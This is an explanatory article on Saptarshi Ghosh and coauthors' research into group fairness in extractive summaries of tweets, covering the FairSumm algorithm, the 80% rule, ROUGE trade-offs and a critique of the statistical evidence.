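# Fairness in Algorithmic Summaries of User-Generated Text: The Work of Saptarshi Ghosh and Coauthors

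## What is a fair summary, and do standard summarizers produce one?

Automatic text summarization uses a computer program to condense a long text, or many short ones, into something a person can read quickly. A collection of social media posts comes from many writers, who belong to different social groups and often disagree. A program that picks 50 posts out of 4,000 therefore also determines how many of the 50 come from women and how many from men, or how many from each side of an election, even if nobody designed it to.

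Saptarshi Ghosh, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, and several coauthors turned this into a research question. *Fairness of Extractive Text Summarization* (Shandilya, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2018), a two-page paper at the Web Conference in Lyon, showed that many existing summarizers do not represent groups fairly, but offered no remedy. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues), a full study, appeared in November 2019 in the proceedings of CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. Its six authors were Abhisek Dash, Anurag Shandilya, Arindam Biswas and Saptarshi Ghosh at Kharagpur, Kripabandhu Ghosh at a Tata research centre in India, and Abhijnan Chakraborty at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. They tested eight standard summarizers on three sets of tweets, then built three algorithms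 that meet a chosen quota for each group, the main one being FairSumm.

Ghosh and his coauthors argue that fairness matters because posts in a summary get far more exposure than other posts, much as top search results do, so a group whose posts the program leaves out loses its audience. In their data, the groups wrote posts of similar quality but said different things, so one group's posts cannot substitute for another's.

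### Extractive summaries and ROUGE

An extractive summary consists of some of the original posts, unchanged. Large language models usually produce abstractive summaries, which consist of new sentences. Dash and colleagues studied only extractive summarizers, which were more common at the time. Fairness is easy to measure in extractive summaries because each post still has an author.

Researchers usually grade a summarizer by its ROUGE score, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much the wording of the program's summary overlaps with that of a reference summary made by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the program's summary, precision is the share of the program's words that appear in the reference, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose the reference reads "this drug gave me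 headaches" and the program returns "drug gave me hives". Three words match, so ROUGE-1 recall is 3/5, precision is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. Two of the reference's four word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 recall is 0.5. These scores don't depend on who wrote the sentences, so a summary drawn entirely from one group could score well.

The authors recruited three annotators to create the reference summaries. All were fluent in English and familiar with Twitter, and none was an author of the study. Each annotator independently selected tweets for each dataset, and the authors averaged the scores against the three summaries.

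### Three sets of tweets

The Claritin set contains 4,037 tweets about an allergy drug, 2,505 by women and 1,532 by men. Figure Eight, a data-labelling company, had released the tweets with the gender of each user. Dash and colleagues removed tweets by users of unknown gender and exact duplicates.

The US-Election set holds 2,120 tweets from the last ten weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign: 1,309 pro-Republican, 658 pro-Democratic and 153 neutral. A tweet is pro-Republican if it supports Donald Trump or attacks Hillary Clinton, pro-Democratic if it does the reverse, and neutral if it takes no side or attacks both candidates. These labels describe the tweets, but the authors presume that the writers lean the same way.

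They collected the MeToo set themselves in October 2018, starting with 10,000 English tweets that used the hashtag #MeToo. Removing duplicates left 3,982. Three annotators then looked at the name and short biography on each account, and the authors kept only the tweets whose writer all three could confidently label a man or a woman. That left 488 tweets, about one in eight, with 275 by women and 213 by men. The set is small and excludes anyone with an ambiguous profile.

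### Three definitions of fairness

Write *N* for the number of posts a group has in the input and *n* for the number it has in the summary. The fraction *n*/*N* is the group's selection rate. Dash and colleagues work with three notions of fairness:

- **Equal representation:** *n* is the same for every group.
- **Proportional representation:** each group's share of the summary equals its share of the input, which amounts to saying that *n*/*N* is the same for every group.
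- **No adverse impact, or the 80% rule:** the selection rates may differ, but no group's rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's rate.

The authors don't favor any one of these notions over the others. They expect different applications to need different ones, and they designed their own algorithms to accept any of the three.

A summary fails the 80% rule if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's. LexRank, one of the eight summarizers, chose 34 tweets by women and 16 by men for its 50-tweet summary of the Claritin set. The selection rate was 34/2,505 (1.36%) for women and 16/1,532 (1.04%) for men. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives about 0.77, so the summary fails. Replacing one tweet by a woman with one by a man would have raised the ratio to 0.84, enough to pass.

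No summary of these datasets can satisfy both equal representation and the 80% rule. If every group gets the same number of places, the ratio of selection rates equals the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. A 25/25 summary therefore has a ratio of 0.61 on Claritin and 0.77 on MeToo, and fails the 80% rule on both. A summary of the election tweets split evenly among the three groups would select neutral tweets at more than eight times the rate of pro-Republican ones. Whoever commissions a "fair" summary has to decide first whether to give groups equal space, however much each group wrote, or individual posts an equal chance of selection.

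Proportional representation and the 80% rule are more similar, but they can also disagree when there are more than two groups. The summarizer LSA gave pro-Democratic tweets 40% of its election summary, though they made up 31% of the input. The 80% rule still counts them as underrepresented, because LSA selected the few neutral tweets at an even higher rate.

The rule comes from American employment law. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact in hiring or promotion. An employer can answer that evidence by showing that the selection procedure is valid for the job.

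The guidelines lost much of their official backing in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination, because unequal outcomes could make an employer liable whatever its likely intent. The US Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from the federal government's personnel regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. These changes don't affect the rule's arithmetic, and the rule never had legal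 force over summaries of tweets. Computer scientists borrowed it as a convenient threshold, but as of late 2026 its official origin is not a reason to trust it.

### Eight summarizers, fifty tweets each

Six of the eight summarizers need no training examples. LexRank builds a network that links tweets with similar wording, and scores a tweet highly if it resembles many other high-scoring tweets. ClusterRank first groups the tweets into clusters, then runs a similar network calculation on the clusters. LSA applies singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, to a table of words against tweets and uses the result to score importance. DSDR selects the tweets from which it can best reconstruct the rest. LUHN scores a tweet by the frequent words in it and their positions. SumBasic also gives more weight to frequent words, but lowers a word's weight once the word appears in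 the summary, to avoid repetition.

The remaining two, called SummaRNN and SummaCNN below, are versions of SummaRuNNer, a neural network that labels each piece of text as in or out of the summary, with a degree of confidence. Its developers had trained it on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and Dash and colleagues used it unchanged. None of the eight programs uses the group label. Dash and colleagues say explicitly that they do not allege that any imbalance is intentional, and they attribute it to the measures that the programs optimize.

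The table gives the make-up of each 50-tweet summary and marks those that break the 80% rule.

| Summarizer | Claritin (women / men) | US-Election (pro-Rep. / pro-Dem. / neutral) | MeToo (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All tweets* | *2,505 / 1,532* | *1,309 / 658 / 153* | *275 / 213* |
| ClusterRank | 33 / 17 | 32 / 15 / 3 | 24 / 26, fails |
| DSDR | 31 / 19 | 28 / 19 / 3, fails | 32 / 18, fails |
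| LexRank | 34 / 16, fails | 27 / 20 / 3, fails | 34 / 16, fails |
| LSA | 35 / 15, fails | 24 / 20 / 6, fails | 20 / 30, fails |
| LUHN | 34 / 16, fails | 34 / 13 / 3, fails | 22 / 28, fails |
| SumBasic | 27 / 23, fails | 27 / 23 / 0, fails | 27 / 23 |
| SummaRNN | 33 / 17 | 34 / 15 / 1, fails | 23 / 27, fails |
| SummaCNN | 30 / 20 | 32 / 17 / 1, fails | 23 / 27, fails |

All 24 summaries violate equal representation. The authors mark 22 as also violating proportional representation, all except DSDR on Claritin and ClusterRank on US-Election. Those two standards leave almost no room for error in a summary of 50, so the looser 80% rule is the better test. Four of the eight summarizers break it on Claritin, seven on US-Election and seven on MeToo.

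Dash and colleagues remark that minority groups in particular are under-represented in most cases. This holds on Claritin, where men, the smaller group, are under-represented in three of the four failures. On US-Election, neutral tweets are under-represented in six of the seven failures, though pro-Republican tweets, the majority, are under-represented in four. The pattern reverses on MeToo, where women wrote 56% of the tweets but are under-represented in five of the seven failures.

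The direction of a program's bias also varies between datasets. LSA and LUHN underrepresented men in the Claritin summaries and women in the MeToo summaries. LexRank rewards resemblance to other tweets, which could explain why it favored the majority in both gender datasets, giving women 68% of the places. On the election tweets, however, it cut the pro-Republican majority from 62% of the input to 54% of the summary.

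In these results, a high ROUGE score did not indicate whether a summary was fair. The two SummaRuNNer models had the best scores on MeToo, with a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.394 compared with 0.229 for the next best summarizer, but both failed the rule. On Claritin, DSDR had the best ROUGE-2 F1, and its summary matched the input proportions almost perfectly.

### How often would chance break the rule?

The 18 failures in 24 summaries do not by themselves prove that standard summarizers are biased. We also need to know how often an unbiased process would fail, and the obvious one to compare against is picking 50 tweets at random. Dash and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the figures below are new calculations from their counts.

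For Claritin, a 50-tweet summary passes the 80% rule only if it contains 17 to 21 tweets by men. The chance that a random draw contains exactly *x* tweets by men is the number of ways to choose *x* of the 1,532 tweets by men and 50 − *x* of the other 2,505, divided by the number of ways to choose 50 of all 4,037. Adding this up for *x* from 17 to 21 gives 53.6%, so a random draw fails 46.4% of the time even though it favors neither group. On MeToo, the passing range is 26 to 30 tweets by women, and a random draw fails 45.3% of the time.

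The test is harder to pass on the election set. A summary of 50 tweets should contain about 3.6 neutral ones, and it passes only if it has three or four and the counts for the other two groups also fall within a narrow range. Only six of the 1,326 ways to divide 50 places among three groups pass, and randomly drawn summaries fail 85.1% of the time.

| Dataset | Failures among the eight summarizers | Failures expected from eight random draws |
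|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 4 | 3.7 |
| US-Election | 7 | 6.8 |
| MeToo | 7 | 3.6 |

On two of the three datasets, then, the summarizers broke the rule about as often as random selection would. The Claritin summaries were, if anything, slightly better balanced than random draws. They typically missed the proportional count of men by 2.7 tweets, compared with 3.4 for a random draw (both figures are root mean squares). With eight summaries and three groups, one or two unusual results are expected by chance, and a few of the election results do look unusual individually. For example, SumBasic left out neutral tweets altogether, which a random draw would do only about 2% of the time.

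The drafters of the EEOC's employment guidelines anticipated this problem. They warned that a gap wider than the four-fifths rule allows may not amount to adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. In that case, they suggested looking at evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, a statistical study published in *Management Science* soon after the guidelines appeared, found that the rule flags even-handed selection a substantial fraction of the time and also misses many cases of real discrimination. Similarly, a summarizer that passes at 50 tweets may still have a tilt that 50 tweets are too few to reveal.

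Longer summaries would have provided stronger evidence. A random draw of 500 tweets from Claritin would break the rule only about 1% of the time, so a summarizer's failure at that length would be hard to attribute to chance. Dash and colleagues ran the summarizers at lengths from 100 to 500 tweets but left out the counts for lack of space. They report several cases in which the same algorithm gave groups very different proportions at different lengths, which is good evidence that the algorithms are unpredictable but poor evidence that they consistently favor one group.

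The counts support the paper's most carefully stated claim, that existing summarizers come with no guarantee of fairness. A client who needs men and women represented in proportion cannot assume that LexRank's summary will comply, whether a failure is due to bias or luck. The introduction's stronger claim, that some groups are "systemically" under-represented, gets only weak support from one 50-tweet summary per method per dataset.

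That support is strongest for MeToo. Eight independent random draws would produce seven or more failures only about 2% of the time, and the summaries strayed from the proportional count by 5.3 tweets, compared with 3.3 expected by chance. But the two SummaRuNNer models returned identical group counts and identical ROUGE scores to three decimal places, so they very probably chose the same tweets and should count once. Six failures in seven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The other methods are not independent either, since they all work from the same 488 tweets and several reward the same frequent words. Five of the original seven failures were against women and two were against men, which suggests that particular methods favour one group on this material, but not that summarizers in general favour men. Distinguishing such a tendency from chance requires many samples from the same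 source, a test that the computer scientists Vijay Keswani and L. Elisa Celis later ran.

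## How do the three fair algorithms work, and what do they cost in quality?

A quota removes an imbalance whether it came from bias or from luck. If a client wants 31 tweets by women and 19 by men, a program can select exactly those numbers and use its measure of quality only to choose which tweets to include from each group. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond ROUGE Scores in Algorithmic Summarization*, introduced FairSumm, which applies such quotas while it selects posts. The 2019 study compared it with two simpler methods. ClasswiseSumm summarizes each group separately and joins the results, and ReFaSumm re-ranks the output of another summarizer.

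All three algorithms need a group label for every post and the number of places each group gets in the summary. In the code that Dash and colleagues released, the user types these numbers into the input file, and so chooses a notion of fairness before running the program. The sample files specify equal representation in a summary of 50 tweets.

### How FairSumm scores a summary

FairSumm gives any possible summary a score, *F*, and searches for a high-scoring summary that fits the quotas. The score has two parts, coverage and diversity, and both depend on sim(*i*, *j*), the similarity of posts *i* and *j*. To compute this similarity, Dash and colleagues turn each tweet into a list of word weights, with higher weights for words that are rare in the dataset, and take the cosine of the angle between two tweets' lists. Tweets with no words in common get 0 and identical tweets get 1. They also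 tried word embeddings, which represent words with related meanings by similar lists of numbers, and FairSumm performed about equally well.

Coverage measures how closely the chosen posts resemble the whole input:

*L*(*S*) = the sum of sim(*i*, *j*) over every post *i* in the summary *S* and every post *j* in the input.

For diversity, the program first sorts the input into clusters of similar posts. Each post *j* has a reward *r<sub>j</sub>*, its average similarity to all the posts. The program adds up the rewards of the chosen posts in each cluster, takes the square root, and sums over the clusters:

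*R*(*S*) = the sum over clusters of √(total *r<sub>j</sub>* of the chosen posts in that cluster).

Because of the square root, a second post from the same cluster adds less to the diversity score than the first. If every reward is 1, two posts from one cluster add √2, or about 1.41, while two posts from different clusters add 2. The full score is *F* = λ₁*L* + λ₂*R*, where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between coverage and diversity.

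This design comes from *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization* (Lin and Bilmes, 2011). A scoring function is submodular if adding a post to a summary never raises the score by more than adding it to a smaller part of that summary would. Finding the best summary is impractical for a large input, but when the score is submodular and never falls as posts are added, simple search methods are guaranteed to find a summary that scores reasonably close to the best.

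In Dash and colleagues' coverage formula, each post adds its own total similarity to the input, whatever the summary already contains. This contradicts their statement that a post adds more coverage to a short summary than to a long one. *F* is still submodular, because submodularity only requires that a post's gain never increase as the summary grows, so the guarantee holds. But only the diversity term discourages repetition.

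Lin and Bilmes also dealt with repetition inside the coverage term. They capped how much a summary's similarity to any one input post can add to its score, so a tenth tweet about headaches adds nothing extra for covering the headache tweets. They found that the cap significantly improved their summaries. FairSumm uses the same coverage formula without the cap.

### A worked example

Suppose women wrote posts *a* and *b*, men wrote *c* and *d*, and the summary has room for two posts. Posts *a* and *b* have a similarity of 0.8, and *c* has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. Post *d* is an outlier, with a similarity of 0.1 to every other post. Each post has a similarity of 1 to itself. The clusters are {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*}, and both weights are 1.

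Post *a* contributes 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.4 to coverage, and so does *b*. Post *c* contributes 2.1 and *d* contributes 1.3. Dividing each by four gives rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.525 and 0.325. For the pair {*a*, *b*}, coverage is 4.8 and diversity is √1.2, or 1.10.

| Pair | Coverage | Diversity | *F* | One post per group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 4.80 | 1.10 | 5.90 | No |
| *a*, *c* (or *b*, *c*) | 4.50 | 1.06 | 5.56 | Yes |
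| *a*, *d* (or *b*, *d*) | 3.70 | 1.34 | 5.04 | Yes |
| *c*, *d* | 3.40 | 1.29 | 4.69 | No |

Without quotas, the best summary is {*a*, *b*}, two similar posts by women. When each group gets one place, the best summary is {*a*, *c*}, which scores about 6% lower.

The outlier *d* stays out in both cases, although pairs that include it have the highest diversity. It would replace *c* only if the diversity weight were at least 2.8 times the coverage weight. The weights therefore matter a good deal, but Dash and colleagues omit both the weights and the number of clusters from their list of parameter settings.

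Adding the missing ceiling would change the result here too. If the score counted each post's coverage only up to half its maximum, {*a*, *c*} would beat {*a*, *b*} by 4.71 to 4.70 without a quota, so a better measure of quality can sometimes produce a balanced summary by itself.

### Caps and the falling threshold

FairSumm enforces quotas by capping the number of tweets from each group. For equal representation in a 50-tweet summary of MeToo, the caps are 25 tweets by women and 25 by men. Dash and colleagues sometimes describe these numbers as minimums, though their formula makes them maximums. Both give the same result when the summary is full, because it can only reach 50 tweets if each group reaches its cap.

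Mathematicians call the collection of all sets that respect such caps a partition matroid. Removing a post from a permitted set never breaks a cap, and if one permitted set is larger than another, the larger set contains a post that could join the smaller one without breaking a cap. The program's early choices therefore can't leave it stuck with a half-empty summary.

The search works as follows:

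1. Find the single post with the highest *F*, and use its score as the first threshold.
2. Go through all the posts, adding any post that fits under its group's cap and raises *F* by at least the threshold.
3. Divide the threshold by 1 + δ, where δ is a small number, and go through the posts again.
4. When the threshold is close to zero, set it to zero for a final pass, which fills any remaining places.

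In the example, with δ = 0.2, the first threshold is 3.17 and the program adds *a*, which fills the women's cap. The next threshold is 2.65, but *c* would add only 2.39, so the program adds nothing. When the threshold drops to 2.20, it adds *c* and stops. Without the caps, the program would have added *b* at the second threshold, for a gain of 2.72.

An ordinary greedy search goes through the whole input once for each post it adds to the summary, always choosing the best one. The threshold method is faster because it can add several posts in one pass, but a post it adds may be slightly worse than the best one available.

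Dash and colleagues took this method from *Continuous-Time Influence Maximization for Multiple Items* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2013), which addressed how to choose the people who should receive recommendations for news and products. The 2019 paper gives the guarantee as 1/(*P* + curvature), where *P* is the number of attributes with quotas. Here *P* is 1 because each dataset has quotas for only one attribute, either gender or political leaning. Curvature ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest fraction of its value that any post loses when it is added last instead of first.

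Du and colleagues proved a guarantee of 1/((1 + 2δ)(*P* + curvature)), but Dash and colleagues leave out the factor 1 + 2δ. For a small δ the difference is minor, and even in the worst case the program reaches nearly half of the best possible *F* under the caps. In the four-post example the curvature is 0.18, so the short formula gives a guarantee of 85% of the best score, and the full one, with δ = 0.2, gives 61%. The program found the best pair. The guarantee covers only *F*, so it doesn't ensure that people will find the summary useful.

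### Two methods that keep an existing summarizer

ClasswiseSumm works with any existing summarizer, so an organization can keep one it already likes. To get 28 tweets by women and 22 by men, it runs the summarizer on the women's tweets alone with a length of 28, runs it on the men's tweets with a length of 22, and joins the two lists. Dash and colleagues used FairSumm without caps.

The drawback is that the two runs are independent, so if men and women make the same point, both halves of the summary may include it. In the four-post example, *c* also loses its advantage over *d*. The two have equal scores among the men's posts alone, because *c* gets no credit for resembling *a* and *b*. ClasswiseSumm could therefore return {*a*, *d*}, which has a lower *F* but includes the outlier.

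ReFaSumm suits a firm that is committed to a proprietary summarizer and can only adjust its output. It passes the summarizer's importance score for each post to FA\*IR, a fair-ranking algorithm that Meike Zehlike and colleagues published in 2017. FA\*IR sorts the posts by score in two queues, one for the larger group and one for the smaller. A table gives the minimum number of posts from the smaller group that must appear by each rank. If the ranking is about to fall below that minimum, FA\*IR takes the highest-scoring remaining post from the smaller group; otherwise it takes the highest-scoring remaining post overall. FA\*IR handles only two groups, so Dash and colleagues could not use ReFaSumm on the election tweets.

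The description of ReFaSumm doesn't fully explain its results. Setting a minimum for the smaller group can't reduce that group's share. But on MeToo, where men are the smaller group, LSA originally chose 30 posts by men and 20 by women, and the two re-ranked summaries have 25 and 22 by men. Ghosh and his coauthors must have applied some further rule, perhaps one that protects women in such cases.

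### ROUGE scores with and without quotas

To measure how fairness affects summary quality, Dash and colleagues ran FairSumm without group caps and called this version DiCoSumm, for diversity and coverage. The table gives F1 scores for DiCoSumm, FairSumm, and whichever of the eight standard summarizers scored highest on each measure.

| Dataset and measure | DiCoSumm | FairSumm, equal | FairSumm, proportional | Best standard summarizer |
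|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin, ROUGE-1 | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.568 | 0.504 (LSA) |
| MeToo, ROUGE-1 | 0.569 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.636 (SummaRuNNer) |
| US-Election, ROUGE-1 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.490 | 0.436 (SummaRNN) |
| Claritin, ROUGE-2 | 0.171 | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.203 (DSDR) |
| MeToo, ROUGE-2 | 0.249 | 0.296 | 0.338 | 0.394 (SummaRuNNer) |
| US-Election, ROUGE-2 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.160 (SummaRNN) |

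FairSumm beat DiCoSumm in every row, and proportional quotas always scored higher than equal ones. With proportional quotas, FairSumm also beat all the standard summarizers on ROUGE-1, so fairness did not reduce quality by that measure. With equal quotas, it scored below SummaRuNNer on MeToo. On ROUGE-2, which counts matching phrases, FairSumm led on none of the three datasets. The neural summarizers were clearly ahead on MeToo and US-Election, and DSDR matched it on Claritin.

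On the election tweets, the authors also tried five of the six splits that pass the 80% rule. The resulting summaries had ROUGE-1 scores between 0.473 and 0.490, so a client could choose any of the five splits with little loss of quality.

ClasswiseSumm usually scored below FairSumm, which Dash and colleagues attribute to repetition between its halves. With proportional quotas, its ROUGE-1 was 0.541 on Claritin, 0.622 on MeToo and 0.454 on US-Election, the last slightly below DiCoSumm's. The US-Election summary also had one neutral tweet too many, giving a 30/15/5 split, which breaks the 80% rule because the neutral group is so small.

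ReFaSumm's effect on ROUGE scores varied with the summarizer. With equal quotas on Claritin, four of the eight ROUGE-1 scores rose and four fell, none by more than 0.035. The MeToo results are harder to trust. SummaRNN's four ROUGE scores are identical to three decimals before and after proportional re-ranking, although at least five tweets must have changed. This looks more like a clerical error than a real result. Ghosh and his coauthors also chose one of FA\*IR's settings because it gave the best ROUGE scores on these same two datasets, which may slightly inflate ReFaSumm's scores.

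The evidence for FairSumm is weak too. Each score comes from a single summary and three annotators, and the authors give no error bars. The equal-quota gain is 0.007 on both Claritin and US-Election, and a gain that small could easily vanish with different annotators. The MeToo gains are larger, but MeToo is the smallest dataset.

### Why would a quota raise ROUGE?

A quota can't raise the maximum of *F*, because a search without the quota could choose any summary that a search with it could. If the quota improves ROUGE, *F* must be an imperfect guide to what the annotators chose. Dash and colleagues suggest that people summarizing tweets tend to represent opinions roughly in proportion to the input, even when they aren't told to be fair, so a proportional summary matches theirs better.

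That could explain why proportional quotas did best, but not why equal quotas also beat DiCoSumm. If proportionality were the whole explanation, equal quotas should have produced lower ROUGE scores than DiCoSumm on both datasets, because DiCoSumm's summaries were closer to proportional. On MeToo, a proportional summary has 28 tweets by women. DiCoSumm chose 30, while equal quotas gave 25. On US-Election, DiCoSumm's 34/12/4 split is far closer to proportional than FairSumm's 17/17/16 under equal quotas.

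The size of the MeToo gain is also puzzling. Moving from DiCoSumm's 30/20 to the proportional 28/22 requires exchanging only two tweets, which could raise ROUGE-1 F1 by about 0.04 at most if they were of average length. The score rose by 0.079, so the two summaries must differ by more than the two tweets needed to meet the quota.

Repetition may be part of the answer. Since FairSumm's coverage term doesn't penalize near-duplicates, DiCoSumm may fill its summary with similar tweets. A cap may remove some of them, as it did when *c* replaced *b* in the example. If so, restoring Lin and Bilmes's ceiling would improve DiCoSumm and shrink the apparent benefit of quotas. Dash and colleagues did not test this.

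### What happens when the labels are wrong?

Most social media platforms don't record the gender or politics of every user, so in practice a program would often have to guess. Dash and colleagues simulated wrong guesses by switching the gender labels of randomly chosen MeToo tweets, running FairSumm on the altered labels, and counting the tweets in the summary by true gender. They did this 100 times for each error rate and averaged the results.

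| Wrong labels | Equal target: women / men | ROUGE-1 F1 | Proportional target: women / men | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 / 25 | 0.613 | 28 / 22 | 0.648 |
| 10% | 27 / 23 | 0.604 | 29 / 21 | 0.633 |
| 20% | 29 / 21 | 0.582 | 30 / 20 | 0.610 |
| 30% | 29 / 21 | 0.590 | 31 / 19 | 0.610 |

The authors conclude that quality is generally robust to wrong labels, and that even with them FairSumm is fairer than many standard summarizers. ROUGE scores did hold up fairly well, but the quotas lost most of their effect. DiCoSumm, which uses no labels, chose 30 women and 20 men. Accurate labels changed the split to 25/25, but with 20% or 30% of the labels wrong the average was 29/21, almost the same as without labels. With a proportional target and 30% of the labels wrong, using the labels was slightly worse than ignoring them, since the average of 31/19 fails the 80% rule and DiCoSumm's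 30/20 passes it.

In the same test, with 30% errors and an equal target, FairSumm's gender balance was within one tweet of DiCoSumm's, but its ROUGE-1 score was still higher, at 0.590 against 0.569. About half of the original gain remained without the change in balance that was supposed to explain it. Running FairSumm with quotas for randomly assigned groups would show how much of the gain depends on gender.

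Real labeling errors would probably do more harm than random ones. A classifier that predicts gender from writing style will tend to mislabel the people whose writing least fits its model of their gender. Quotas based on its predictions could then favor the most stereotypical members of each group, even if the totals were right.

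## Is counting posts by social group the right measure of fairness?

FairSumm can produce summaries that meet any quota, but someone still has to justify the quota. Dash and colleagues argue from two premises: the groups write posts of equal quality, and they hold different opinions. If both are true, each group should get a fair share of the summary.

To compare the quality of the tweets, the authors counted the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each one, since these words carry most of the information. In the Claritin dataset, men's tweets averaged 8.19 such words and women's 8.61. The authors also measured the fraction of a tweet's word pairs that appeared in the reference summaries, which was 0.22 for men and 0.20 for women. In the other two datasets, the groups' scores had very similar distributions.

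These measures are crude, because a false or pointless tweet can be full of nouns. For Claritin, the paper reports only averages, but two groups with equal averages can still differ in their best tweets. A summarizer is meant to pick those best tweets, and a 50-tweet summary includes only about one tweet in 80.

The evidence that the groups' opinions differ comes from the three annotators who made the reference summaries. They found that the groups mostly said very different things. Women criticized Claritin much more than men did. Most women's #MeToo tweets supported the movement, while many men's tweets complained about its side effects, such as false accusations. The paper's sample tweets probably exaggerate this contrast, because the authors chose tweets with the hashtags that each gender used most. In the election tweets, the groups' opinions differ by definition, since the labels record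 which side a tweet takes.

### From opinions to groups

If groups deserve places in a summary because their opinions differ, a quota works only to the extent that group membership matches opinion. Dash and colleagues themselves describe a case where it fails. Suppose groups A and B each wrote half the posts. Everyone in A holds the same view, while the members of B hold ten different ones. Equal and proportional representation both give each group five places in a ten-post summary. A's five posts repeat one view and B's five cover at most five, so the summary includes at most six of the eleven views. One post from A and nine from B could have covered ten.

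The authors call this a special case and leave the choice between representing groups and representing opinions for future work. But a milder version of the problem arises whenever one group's opinions vary more than another's.

A quota also doesn't control which of a group's posts are selected. In the four-post example from the previous section, the men's place went to *c*, which resembled the women's posts, and the outlier *d* was left out.

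One can still argue for counting by social group, because a place in the summary brings attention to the writer as well as to the view, and a group label is usually easier to check than a list of opinions. But someone must choose the groups, and a summary that balances men and women may over-represent one party, age group or language. Dash and colleagues regard this choice as a normative decision, which the law may settle in some applications and a platform's guidelines in others. Their algorithms take the choice as given. FairSumm could accept quotas for several attributes at once, but with two attributes its guaranteed minimum would fall from about half of the best possible score to about a third.

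### What six readers thought

Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness for Whom?*, asked whether readers perceive the same unfairness that researchers find by counting posts. They recruited three men and three women, aged 18 to 30, who knew about American politics and #MeToo. The participants read only the text of 50 election tweets, split almost evenly among the three political groups, and 50 MeToo tweets, half by women and half by men.

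The readers then judged 21 summaries of 15 tweets each, which FairSumm had produced with a known mix of groups. The election summaries ranged from evenly balanced to entirely one-sided apart from a few neutral tweets. The MeToo summaries contained between 0 and 14 tweets by men. Readers rated each summary on a four-step scale from "very fair" to "very unfair" and said whether they had based their judgment on groups, opinions, both or something else.

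On the election tweets, readers' judgments followed the group counts. Most readers called the lopsided summaries very unfair and the balanced ones very fair, and they usually cited both groups and opinions. On the MeToo tweets, the authors found no correlation between the gender mix and readers' fairness votes, and readers mostly cited opinions.

The source of the labels could explain this difference. The election labels come from the text of the tweets, so a reader can hardly miss 12 tweets for Trump and none for Clinton. The gender labels come from account names and biographies, which the readers never saw, so the experiment can't show whether readers care about gender balance. The same six people might have objected to an all-female summary if they had known the writers' gender.

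The MeToo result does count against the premise that social groups express different opinions. The readers had just read all 50 tweets, so if men and women had mostly said different things, a summary with 15 tweets by women and none by men should have looked more slanted to them than one with an 8/7 split. Gender seems to have been a poor guide to opinion, at least in these 50 tweets.

### Scoring a summary by its opinions

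Shandilya and colleagues next built Perceived Opinion Bias, a measure that ignores groups. Each reader lists every distinct opinion in the 50 tweets, and the researchers pool the lists. For each summary, every reader then scores every opinion: 1 if the summary represents it completely, 0.5 if somewhat adequately, −0.5 if inadequately, and −1 if it is absent. The researchers average the six readers' scores for each opinion and take the Gini coefficient of the averages. This coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it.

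The table shows how closely this score and ROUGE each correlate with the readers' votes. A correlation of 1 would mean that a score and the votes always rise and fall together.

| Batch | Summaries | ROUGE-1 and "very fair" votes | Perceived Opinion Bias and "very unfair" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 3 neutral tweets | 7 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Election, 5 neutral tweets | 6 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MeToo | 8 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

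Shandilya and colleagues conclude that ROUGE cannot capture perceived fairness and that their own score is more reliable, but they tested too few summaries to establish either claim. With seven summaries, ROUGE's measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, and their score's 0.84 with anything from about 0.2 to 0.98. The ranges also overlap in the other two batches. ROUGE's correlations are moderate and positive in all three batches, so it may partly capture perceived fairness.

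The comparison also gives the new score an advantage, because the same six people cast the votes and scored the opinions. A high correlation therefore partly means that they agreed with themselves. The reference summaries for ROUGE came from other people: 15 left-leaning and 15 right-leaning American crowd workers for the election tweets, and five men and five women for MeToo.

Using this balanced panel may have kept ROUGE from detecting bias. A summary with 12 pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones scored about as well as one with six of each. If right-leaning workers chose mostly pro-Republican tweets, the one-sided summary would match half the references closely and the other half poorly. The balanced summary would match all of them moderately, so their average scores could be the same.

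A more basic problem is that the Gini coefficient divides by the average score, which can be zero or negative here. Suppose a summary fully represents six of ten opinions, scoring 1 each, and omits four, scoring −1 each. The average is 0.2 and the Gini coefficient is 2.4, far above its usual maximum of 1. If the summary represents five and omits five, the average is 0 and the coefficient is undefined. If it represents four and omits six, the coefficient is −2.4, so a summary that omits more opinions appears less biased. A 15-tweet summary of 50 distinct tweets could easily fall in this range.

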